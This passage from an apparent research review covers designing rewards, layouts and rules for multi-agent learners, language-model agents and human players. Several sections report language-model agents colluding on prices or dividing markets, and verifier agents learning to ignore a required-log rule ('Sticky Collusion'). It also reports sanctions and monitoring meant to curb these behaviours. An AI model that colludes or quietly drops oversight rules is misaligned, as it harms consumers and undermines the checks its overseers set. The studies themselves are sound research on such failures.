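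Their alternative, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between agents' rewards, so the payments scale with the game's rewards. When one agent exploits another in a prisoner's dilemma, the exchange swaps their payoffs. A lone defector that would have received 0 while its partner lost 3 now loses 3 itself, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy. DRIVE kept agents cooperating under all four schedules, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. However, DRIVE's own developers ran the test, and the method relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. An agent that misstates its reward can impose an undeserved penalty on another, and if no agent reports, the original dilemma returns.

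The choice of score also matters. This test included Harvest, an environment in which apples grow back more slowly as agents strip a patch. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments for testing learners in social dilemmas, includes three versions of Harvest and tests agents trained to value the rewards of others. Such agents can become so restrained that they collect no apples, while the suite's measure of cooperation stays high. A designer trained on that measure alone could learn to reward agents for collecting nothing.

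## Changing layout and dynamics instead of rewards

The designers in the previous section changed agents' rewards. A designer can also change the environment's layout, for example by opening or closing a city road or moving warehouse shelves. Such a change alters the transition rule P_θ instead of the reward r_θ, and it can have the opposite of its intended effect once agents adapt.

### A free road that lengthens every trip

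In the standard version of the Braess network described earlier, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow and take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 of them and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

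The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, so it is always faster than a wide road. Every driver now goes from Start to A to B to End. Both narrow roads carry all 4,000 drivers, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who switched back to one of the old routes would take 85 minutes.

The city can close the link, slow traffic on it or charge a toll. The next table compares a delay on the link with a toll that drivers consider equally bad. Travel times include the delay but not the toll.

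| Delay or toll, in minutes | Drivers on the link | Average trip with the delay | Average trip with the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 85 | 80 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25, or link closed | 0 | 65 | 65 |

The toll does better because the city can return the money to drivers, but not the lost time. The best toll also beats closing the link, since 500 drivers can use the link without crowding the narrow roads much. But to set that toll, the city has to know how drivers trade money against time, which it doesn't need to know to close a road.

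Layout also differs from payment in whom it affects and when. A designer can pay one agent and not another, but closing a road closes it to ambulances too. A designer can also promise a payment that falls due only if somebody deviates, whereas a wall is always there and obstructs even agents that would have behaved well without it. But a wall works even if agents don't believe the designer, because they discover it as soon as they walk into it.

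Finally, many layout changes are all or nothing, such as adding or removing a road. A half-measure can be worse than doing nothing. In the table, a 5-minute delay makes every trip longer without getting any drivers to stop using the link.

### The gradient through the dynamics

Some changes are gradual, such as the chance that a gate is open. For these, a designer can calculate a gradient. Suppose first that the agents' policies stay fixed and that θ affects only the transition rule. Let J be the designer's score, for example the expected discounted sum of everyone's rewards. With a starting distribution μ, the probability of a path through the game is

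μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P_θ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P_θ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The derivative of an expected score is the expected value of the score times the derivative of the path's log-probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the P_θ terms depend on θ. A transition cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its term multiplies only the later ones, whose expected total is the value V of the next state. This gives

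∂J/∂θ = E[ Σ_t γ^(t+1) · V(s_{t+1}) · ∂log P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)/∂θ ].

The designer should therefore make a transition more likely if it leads to a better state than the alternatives do. Zhang and colleagues, who redrew mazes to slow down a path-finding agent, derive this gradient by treating the environment as an agent that observes the current state and action and chooses the next state. The ordinary policy-gradient theorem then applies to the environment.

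If the agents respond to the design, their policies depend on θ as well, and the π terms no longer drop out. For agents that choose independently, they add

E[ Σ_t γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) · Σ_i ∂log π_i(aⁱ_t | s_t; θ)/∂θ ],

where Q is the designer's expected total after the joint action a_t. This is the same response effect that appears in hypergradients through rewards.

In the Braess network, the drivers' response reverses the sign of the gradient. At a delay of 15 minutes, 2,000 drivers use the link. If they all kept their routes, one more minute of delay would lengthen the average trip by half a minute. But 200 of them leave the link, which reduces congestion on the narrow roads and shortens the average trip by 1.5 minutes, for a net reduction of one minute. A designer who computed the gradient with routes held fixed would speed the link up, which would lengthen the average trip.

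Accounting for the drivers' response is still not enough if the search starts with the link at zero travel time. Adding a small delay to the link lengthens trips without changing any driver's route, so the full gradient also favours a faster link, although closing the link would save every driver 15 minutes.

*Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a formula with both terms for a single policy that shares one cost with the designer. The proof uses a value function with two copies of the environment's parameters, one for the current step and one for all later steps. The direct term is the derivative with respect to the first copy alone. To estimate it, the algorithm slightly perturbs the parameters at each step and trains a network to predict the resulting cost, while valuing later steps at the unperturbed setting. Unlike the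 formula above, this method does not require the designer to know P_θ or its derivative.

In a simulated test, the algorithm placed five relay drones for 271 users and learned how to route their messages. Its final costs differed by 0.56% on average from those of a search given the exact model.

A corollary shows that, in the single-policy setting, the response term vanishes if the policy is optimal for the shared, entropy-regularised cost, because a small change in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on the cost. In the Braess network, by contrast, each driver's route is optimal for that driver but not for the average trip, and the response term was larger than the direct one. The theorem also requires parameters that vary continuously, and Srivastava leaves discrete ones to future work.

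### Generating layouts wall by wall

A maze designer can't take the derivative with respect to a wall, but can take it with respect to the probability of placing one. Zhang and colleagues train a generator, a neural network with weights w that starts from an empty map and adds one wall at a time. It may not block the exit completely. If μ_w(θ) is the probability of producing layout θ, then

∂E[score]/∂w = E[ score · ∂log μ_w(θ)/∂w ].

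The generator's weights change smoothly even though every layout is discrete, but each score requires running an agent in a finished maze.

The score was the number of steps the agent took to get out. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator against four agents on maps from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 cells, and it produced a different kind of maze for each:

| Agent | Maze that delays it most |
|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest path | One long, narrow corridor without forks |
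| Searches depth-first | Broad areas with a single entrance, where it visits every cell twice |
| Keeps a wall on its right | Zigzag walls in a highly symmetric pattern |
| Deep Q-network with limited training | Many forks |

Training was smooth against the first three agents but erratic against the Q-network, whose ability kept changing. Zhang and colleagues expect that training the Q-network more thoroughly before each update would help.

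The gradient method was tested separately, on mazes with soft walls, which block the agent only with some probability. The designer spread a total blocking probability of 1 over a 5 × 5 map, with at most 0.5 per cell. The best plan is to put 0.5 on each of the two cells next to the start or next to the exit, which adds an average of one step to an eight-step path. The method found such a plan against both the shortest-path agent and the Q-network.

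These experiments each involve a single agent and a hostile designer, but they show that the best layout depends on how the agent decides as well as on its goal. All four agents had the same goal, to leave, but a maze full of forks would barely slow an agent that knows the shortest path.

### Levels that make agents stronger

Other researchers use the same process for training, but with a score that measures how much the agents can still learn. A generator proposes levels, agents play them, and the score determines which levels come next.

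*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) chooses a level θ and an opponent π′ together, looking for the pair with the highest regret, V^θ(π\*, π′) − V^θ(π, π′), where π is the student's policy and π\* is the best possible policy for that level and opponent. A level that nobody can win causes no regret, so the method does not favor it. The opponents are past versions of the student, each with its own list of levels that gave the student trouble. For two-player zero-sum games in which both players see everything, the paper proves that if training reaches equilibrium, the student plays a Nash equilibrium in every level it trains on, but it does not prove that training reaches equilibrium. In a laser-tag game and a car race, students trained with MAESTRO beat students trained with six combinations of earlier methods on human-designed levels that none had seen. They also beat specialists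 that had trained only on the test level. The paper leaves cooperative and mixed-motive games to future work.

Regret is hard to measure because the best policy is unknown. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) instead rewards the level designer for the students' uncertainty. It trains two networks to predict each student's return and favours levels where the predictions disagree. The students' rewards would be a poor guide in a competitive game. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hider can score well because it is skilled or because the seekers are bad.

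One test used a game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and a ramp. Hiders learn to barricade themselves, seekers learn to use the ramp to climb over, and hiders finally learn to take the ramp away first. This last stage was reached in 25% of training runs when the objects were placed randomly, and in 89% when a designer placed them to maximise disagreement. Rewarding the designer for the size of the prediction error instead raised this to 100%, but in a separate maze task that reward led the designer to favour levels that were merely random.

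Neither method tries to make the outcome within a level good for the agents. A regret-seeking generator used to design a road network would look for the one that drivers handle worst.

### Maps for a shared resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies how walls affect 12 self-interested agents that share an orchard. An apple's chance of growing back each step is 10% with more than four apples nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

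On an open map, the agents first learned to harvest so efficiently that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random. Then they learned to use the beam, which kept some agents out of play at all times, and the apples recovered. Without the beam, harvesting stayed much less sustainable. The option to exclude others, which is part of the dynamics, thus protected the resource without any change in rewards.

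Perolat and colleagues then compared maps divided into walled regions. Three had the same apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. This advantage faded over time when the regions were equally rich, but it lasted on a fourth map where one region was richer than the rest. Agents gained no advantage from learning first when regions had several entrances or there were no inner walls.

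The map comparison concerns only inequality. The evidence that exclusion makes harvesting sustainable comes from the beam results and from another test on the open map, in which only one of the 12 agents could fire the beam. That agent took over a small territory and kept it productive, while the other 11 depleted the rest of the map.

In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) searched for maps with a desired property instead of drawing them by hand, as Perolat and colleagues had. They trained a network to compress maps into a short list of numbers, then searched over those numbers. In a similar harvesting game with four agents, the average reward was 0.61. The search found one map that lowered it to 0.05 by scattering the resources and another that raised it to 0.92 by clustering the resources and removing walls.

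Everett and colleagues then used maps to change what agents learn. One of the four agents could fire a beam, which it normally used to drive the others off. The team collected maps on which no agent was hit, typically because walls separated the armed agent from the rest, and trained new agents on those maps alone. Conflict fell from 0.51 to 0.05 and equality rose from 0.33 to 0.78. The group's total reward fell because the armed agent no longer kept the resources to itself.

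Walls increased equality here because only one agent had a beam, and the walls could protect the others from that agent. In the orchard, where every agent had a beam, walls reduced equality by helping whichever agent learned to hold the entrance.

The armed agent became peaceful because it never learned that firing increases its reward. If it kept learning on ordinary maps, where firing is rewarded, it would probably learn to fire. In a second experiment, Everett and colleagues took the opposite approach and made a racing agent safer by training it on the tracks where agents crashed most. Its crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, while its reward fell by 5%. Exposure worked because a crash hurts the agent that causes it. More exposure would have taught the armed agent to fire more, because the beam hurts someone else.

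### Movable shelves and roundabouts

Layout design is most advanced for robots that share a floor. In *Co-Optimization of Environment and Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Navigation*, Gao, Yang and Prorok (2024) alternate between training the robots' navigation policy and training a generator that places obstacles for given starts and goals. In a simulated warehouse with sliding shelves, four robots took shorter routes and had fewer near-collisions with the generated layout than with a regular or random one. The advantage grew as the number of obstacles rose from 4 to 16.

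Adding an obstacle can also help robots avoid each other. When 8 to 16 robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side, they came too close to each other less often with an obstacle in the middle than with an empty floor, because the obstacle led them all to circle the same way. Larger groups did best with larger obstacles, but an obstacle that was too big forced long detours. Under smoothness assumptions, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the layout generator stays near a local optimum, which shifts as the robots learn.

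A successor, *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation* (Gao, Fadini and colleagues, 2026), replaces trial and error with exact derivatives. Its method computes the best trajectories for a layout, uses implicit differentiation to find how they would change if each obstacle moved, and then moves the obstacles to increase a safety score. The score falls as robots pass closer to obstacles or to each other.

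| Scenario | Optimised layout | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.944 | 0.909 (regular), 0.913 (random) |
| Roundabout, 12 vehicles | 0.652 | 0.586 (none), 0.607 (large) |
| Narrow passage | 0.787 | 0.767 (narrow approach), 0.741 (wide approach) |

The optimised layout had the highest score in all six scenarios, but the method maximises this score, so other measures are more informative. Collisions occurred only in the eight-robot warehouse, at 0.06 per robot with regular shelves, 0.14 with random shelves and 0 with the optimised layout. Planning trajectories in that warehouse took less than half as long with the optimised layout as with the others. The best approach to the narrow passage had a tighter angle on one side, so that one vehicle arrived first and the others followed.

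However, these vehicles share a goal. The 2024 policy maximises the reward averaged over all robots, and the 2026 method plans every trajectory in one optimisation of the total cost, so a robot gives way whenever that helps the group. A driver who cares only about arriving early might speed up to get through the narrow passage first, but neither study tests such drivers.

In the Braess network, a dispatcher who chose routes for all 4,000 drivers to minimise the average trip time would send 500 of them over the added link, which takes no time to cross. This would cut the average from 65 minutes to 64.7. A method that assumes cooperative drivers would therefore recommend building the link, but drivers who choose their own routes would then take 80 minutes.

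## Experiments with agents built on language models

A reinforcement learner adapts by updating numbers, such as a table of estimates or the weights of a neural network. An agent built on a large language model, a network trained to predict text, usually keeps its weights fixed. In each round it receives a prompt with the rules, its goal and the results of earlier rounds, and it replies with an action. A program then adds the new result to the next prompt, often with the model's own notes. The agent learns about its environment only from this text, called its context.

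### Responding to payoffs or to wording

A designer cannot pass a gradient through an agent built on a language model. The agent receives a tax rate as words in a prompt, and a small change in the rate may alter its reply a lot or not at all. The designer therefore has to treat the agents as a black box, without any guarantee that their regret stays small. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of whether populations of language models respond smoothly to incentives, as theories based on average behaviour assume, and finds that none of the tested populations did.

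Prompt wording can change agents' behaviour even when payoffs stay the same. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first also included a caution against undermining profitability, and the second included a note that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second.

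A language model's training data also includes texts about cartels, tax policy and the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may recognise an experiment and act as those texts suggest. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a similar pricing game with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The firms charged an average of $1.67 when the prompt described a market. When it presented the same task as a symbolic maths problem, they charged an average of $2.83, which is above the monopoly price of $1.93.

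To show that agents adapt to incentives, an experiment should vary the payoffs and the wording separately. Adaptive agents should respond to changes in payoffs and ignore changes in wording. A designer who wants to use equilibrium theory also needs evidence that the agents end up choosing actions close to the best available to them.

### A tax designer and a hundred workers

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) set up a tax problem like the AI Economist's, with language models as both designer and workers. Each of the 100 workers has a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data, and a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success or a 45-year-old teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. A worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earns its skill times its hours. As in the AI Economist, the workers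 share the tax revenue equally and weigh income against effort.

In one version, the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with its taxes. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility, set so that a mismatch of one tax bracket cuts utility in half.

The designer can raise or lower each of seven marginal tax rates by up to 20 percentage points per tax year. Its prompt includes income and utility histograms, recent welfare scores, and the best results so far with the rates that produced them. This replay of past results takes the place of a training algorithm, but the prompt must also include instructions for using them. Welfare fell from 85% to 63% of the estimated optimum without the instruction to settle on the best schedule found, and to 78% without the instruction to explore.

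The workers get even more direct help. One sample prompt states that working less lowered the worker's utility and that the worker should now work more than 10 hours. Ordinary code has already compared the results and found the direction of improvement, so it is unclear how much of the adaptation comes from the language model.

The designer also has to wait for the workers to respond, as it does with reinforcement learners. Welfare reached 62% of the estimated optimum with tax years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128, and longer years brought no further gain. After a tax change, the workers' utility stopped changing within about 120 steps, though this does not show that they had settled on the hours that were best for them.

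In Karten and colleagues' experiments, the designer's taxes produced lower welfare than the Saez taxes, although the abstract says the designer improves on the Saez formula. With seven brackets, welfare was 93% higher under the designer's taxes than under US federal rates, and 114% higher under the "Saez" schedule. Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity for this case, so they tried variations on the designer's own schedule and used the best one as the Saez schedule. It was therefore not an independent benchmark, and the comparison shows that a local search could still raise welfare by about 10%. In a simpler version with three brackets and no satisfaction judgements, they applied the formula itself, again starting from the designer's solution, and it also produced higher welfare than the designer's taxes.

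The 93% gain over US rates is hard to interpret. A worker the model labels dissatisfied can have half the utility of one it labels satisfied, so a tax schedule could nearly double measured welfare by changing those labels, even if nobody's hours or income changed.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024, more than two years older than the leading models of late 2026. The choice of model affects the result; in a separate comparison, GPT-4o reached 98% of the maximum welfare and Llama reached 90%.

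### Published rules and automatic fines

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published rules with automatic penalties could stop two language-model firms from dividing such a market between them. Each firm can make two products, one for $40 per unit and the other for $50, with its rival's costs reversed. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues, each firm had learned to specialise in the product that cost it less to make and leave the other to its rival.

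Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- Ungoverned firms were told only to maximise long-run profit.
- "Constitutional" firms also received a fixed notice that prohibited collusion and market division and warned of possible monitoring, but carried no penalties.
- "Institutional" firms faced a published set of rules, a monitoring program and real deductions from their profits.

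The monitoring program, which doesn't use a language model, checks public market data for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output levels, market concentration and specialisation. A firm receives a warning for its first violation, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. Firms can reduce their penalties by complying for two rounds. In every round, each firm's prompt shows its status, its fines, its rival's status and how to regain good standing.

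The scheme relies on a deterrence condition. Let p be the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S the expected loss from that penalty and Δπ the extra profit per round from colluding. Collusion doesn't pay if

p · S ≥ Δπ.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes human sanctions in the same terms, as penalties meant to make collusion pay less than compliance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not estimate p, S or Δπ, but we can use the market's demand curve to see roughly how large they are. If the price is 100 minus half of total output, each firm earns about $1,444 per round in the Nash equilibrium. If each sells only its cheap product at the monopoly price, it earns $1,800, which is $356 more. A 35% fine is then $630, which deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, a probability of 20% is enough.

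Each condition had 90 runs. The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their Nash equilibrium levels.

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

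The institutional scheme lowered the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance and by 1.21 compared with the notice alone. The tier fell in all six model pairings, three with identical models and three with different ones. The notice had no reliable effect. For two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average tier was higher with the notice (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement was frequent, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

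Mixed pairs of agents colluded about as much as identical pairs. By contrast, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from each other.

The tier measures how firms divide the market, not whether they overcharge. Lin and colleagues had often seen firms make about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand curve above, this split gives a price of $57.50, below the Nash price of $63.33, and each firm earns slightly less than in equilibrium. Buyers are better off, yet the split counts as severe collusion. The fall in profits is not a reliable measure of overcharging either, because fines account for some of it.

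The institutional prompts also include an instruction to diversify across products, which is what the tier rewards. The constitutional notice prohibits specialisation too, but it isn't updated every round with the firm's status and progress. To find out whether the firms responded to the fines or to this repeated reminder, researchers would have to show them the same messages without deducting any money. The study provides good evidence that the whole package reduces specialisation, but it does not isolate adaptation to payoffs. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all fast, cheap models from 2025 and more than a year behind the leading models of late 2026.

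### Small fines and large damages

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested fines in a pricing game where a copy of the model that played the firms acted as a warden and set the fines. The average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64, a change well within the margin of error, and stayed above the competitive price of $1.47.

The deterrence condition explains this result. Each firm earned 27.4 per period without the warden, compared with 22.3 in the Nash equilibrium, so about 18% of its profit came from collusion. The warden's fines were generally only a few percent of profit, too little to deter collusion even if it fined the firms every time. This result is therefore consistent with the Cournot market, where fines of 35% or more worked.

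Telling the firms that they would be monitored lowered the average price to $1.62. Telling them to avoid collusion raised it to $1.90, but their profits fell, so they were pricing badly rather than colluding more effectively. The much newer GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, which suggests that some of the failures came from the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025.

Garra tested a penalty that grows with the overcharge, in which the program deducted from each firm's payoff the damages it could expect to pay, given the chance of detection. Prices under the prompt that had produced the most overcharging fell close to the Nash level, and the two prompts no longer led to significantly different prices. A written warning reduced overcharging but did not eliminate it. The penalty experiment comes closest to showing adaptation to payoffs, because changing the payoffs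 moved prices and made the wording matter less. But the original comparison had 21 runs per prompt, so a small remaining difference would be easy to miss. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from August 2025 and was more than a year old by the end of 2026.

### Habits stored in the context

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether agents change their behaviour once the incentive behind it disappears, using three models from 2026 (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Two agents check each other's work. A rule requires them to reject any work that arrives without a complete log, but the message limit is too short for a log. Accepting correct work earns 10 points, so the agents learn to ignore the rule. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model when both agents had begun to ignore it, then continued each history under different conditions.

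| Share of episodes in which both agents broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The behaviour depended on the agents' record of past rounds, and erasing that record stopped it immediately. GPT-6-Luna broke the rule far less often when the penalty came with a message explaining the violation than when it came without one, even though the payoffs were the same in both conditions.

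However, the payoffs never gave the agents a clear reason to drop the habit. Once the reward stopped, neither verdict earned anything. The 10-point penalty only cancelled the 10 points for accepting correct work, so the deterrence condition was only just met. The agents kept a habit that no longer earned them points, but Cahyono's results do not show that they would keep one that lost them many points.

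### Language models as designers

A language model can also act as the designer for ordinary reinforcement learners. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) distinguishes this role from an agent's because the model's work can end before the agents are deployed. The agents then respond to numbers, so only the designer is sensitive to wording.

In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to set taxes or incentives in three social dilemmas. The prompt describes the problem and lists every earlier design with its score. The model proposes a new design, the agents train under it, and a program adds the outcome to the list. The next table shows roughly how many designs each method evaluated before it settled (calculated from the reported number of steps) and its final score.

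| Designer | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 designs, 46.4 | 30 designs, 35.6 | 6 designs, 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 designs, 44.4 | 30 designs, 39.2 | 7 designs, 24.4 |
| AI Economist method | 980 designs, 44.7 | 820 designs, 43.9 | 1,010 designs, 23.5 |

The language models needed far fewer trials than the reinforcement-learning designer, which matters when agents must retrain for each trial. Final scores were similar in two games, but the reinforcement-learning designer did clearly better in Cleanup. It gave agents a reward of about 2.75 for cleaning the river, while Gemini typically stopped near 2.0. Gasztowtt and colleagues report that the language models avoided extreme incentives and tended to make small changes to earlier designs.

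The AI Economist method was also a weaker baseline than it seems. A simple search that usually repeats the best design so far and occasionally tries a random one matched it in Harvest and Escape Room with fewer trials. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the economic data that the AI Economist's tax network observes, its performance did not change. A fixed set of tax rates was enough, so learning to set rates from the data made the problem harder than necessary.

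The language models did much worse when the prompt asked them to maximise an unnamed function without describing the game. They evidently drew on prior knowledge, but the test can't separate general economic understanding from memory of these games, because all three, or close variants, appear in published research. Both models date from 2024 and are more than two years older than those of late 2026. The agents were reinforcement learners that retrained under every design, so this study did measure the designer's score after the agents had adapted.

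### Writing and revising reward programs

A designer that writes code, rather than choosing a few numbers, can reward specific steps in a task. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) applies this approach to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and get 20 points for each soup they deliver. These points come so late that the cooks often fail to learn how to pass ingredients or stay out of each other's way.

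The language model writes four programs that give each cook bonus rewards for intermediate steps. New cooks train under each program, and the method ranks the programs by soup points alone, so the bonuses don't count toward a program's rank. The model then receives the scores and three diagnostics: how evenly the bonuses are split, whether both cooks tend to receive them at the same time, and how closely the cooks' actions depend on each other. It uses this feedback to write four more programs.

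| Kitchen | Points without bonuses | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The bonuses helped most where the cooks had to hand over ingredients or keep moving around a ring without blocking each other. But Urgun and Gungor compared them with no bonuses, not with bonuses written by an experienced person. The comparison also doesn't show that the diagnostics helped, since a second round of four programs might have found a better one without them. The cooks share a goal, so these results are weak evidence about social dilemmas. Urgun and Gungor do not name the language model, so readers can't judge how it compares with current ones.

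More recent work lets the designer test policies before setting them. *Economic World Model* (November 2026) compares a language-model designer that sets policy directly with one that first plans using a model of the economy. When the goal was to raise GDP through tax policy, planning improved the designer's total reward by about 6%. Simulated workers also worked more hours, consistent with the stronger after-tax incentive to work.

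## Tests with people and in working markets

People cannot learn under thousands of trial designs as simulated agents can. A designer that needed a thousand episodes to find a good rule would need a thousand paid groups, most of them playing under bad rules. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, avoid this by training the designer on models that imitate people, then testing the result with real people.

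### Training on imitations of people

The method has four steps:

1. People play a game for money under a range of simple rules.
2. Researchers fit simulated players to the recorded games, so that they act as people did in the same situation.
3. A designer learns by reinforcement, with the simulated players as its agents.
4. New people play under the learned rule and under rival rules. Researchers can use the new records to improve the simulated players and repeat the process.

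The designer now predicts the agents' response with a statistical model of past behaviour instead of an equilibrium or a simulated learning run. The simulated players don't change while the designer trains. They can react to events within a game as people did, but they cannot discover a new strategy in response to a new rule.

### A rule chosen by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, looked for a way of sharing money that most players would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the designer divides it among them. One player, called the head, receives 10 coins per round. The other three, the tail players, each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

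The learned rule competed with three standard ones. Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head contributes 5 of its 10. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2, which the three rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Basis for division | Head receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
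| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares create a social dilemma, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin it contributes. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma by returning 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, but it preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule can discourage the head from contributing. If the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute them all, the head ends up with 8.8 coins by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. If they have 6 coins each, the head ends up with 11.2 by contributing everything. In a first experiment with 756 people, heads contributed less under this rule when the other players were poorer.

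In the main experiments, people played ten practice rounds with equal shares and then ten rounds under each of two rules. They then voted on which rule to use for four final rounds, and each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes. The session took 20 to 30 minutes, and people earned up to £8.

| Alternative to the learned rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
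|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested agents | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian principle, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on the players' endowments. It won 64.5% of votes when all players had equal endowments and 54.5% when tail players had 6 or 8 coins. When tail players had 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from an even split.

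Much of environment design assumes that agents are self-interested. Koster and colleagues tested this assumption by training a second designer in the same way, but on agents that maximised their own earnings. With unequal endowments, the assumption led to a bad design. The designer learned to give most of the fund to the tail players, who have three of the four votes. But human head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players. With equal endowments, the assumption worked well enough, since people had no clear preference between the two designers' rules.

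The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poor players too little credit for contributing most of their coins and were less willing than the learned rule to give a rich free-rider a low payout.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can favour a rule that harms a minority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the designer's objective.

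### Temporary exclusion from a common pool

In the voting game, the fund resets each round, but Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a pool that players can exhaust. It starts with 200 units, and each round the designer offers some or all of it to four players. They keep part of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and it cannot recover once it reaches zero.

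If the designer offers everyone 50 units and each of the four players keeps 14, the remaining 144 grow to just over 200 and the pool is full again. The group can take 56 units per round this way indefinitely. If all four keep everything, they get 200 units in total and the game ends. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this kind of research, notes that such games often have equilibria that sustain the resource as well as equilibria that deplete it.

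The simple rules combined equal and proportional division. With R units in the pool and cᵢ the amount that player i returned in the previous round, player i received

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / (sum of all players' returns).

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Games lasted up to 40 rounds, but players did not know the number. Under equal division (w = 1), 5% of games survived to the end, and with an even mixture (w = 0.5), 30% did. Under proportional division (w = 0), 60% survived, but never with all four players, because a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in later rounds. A single player often ended up with the whole pool.

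Under the learned rule, 65% of games survived, and in more than half of those all four players remained active. Compared with proportional division, the best of the simple rules, the learned rule raised the players' total earnings by about 150% and lowered the Gini coefficient of those earnings from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2.

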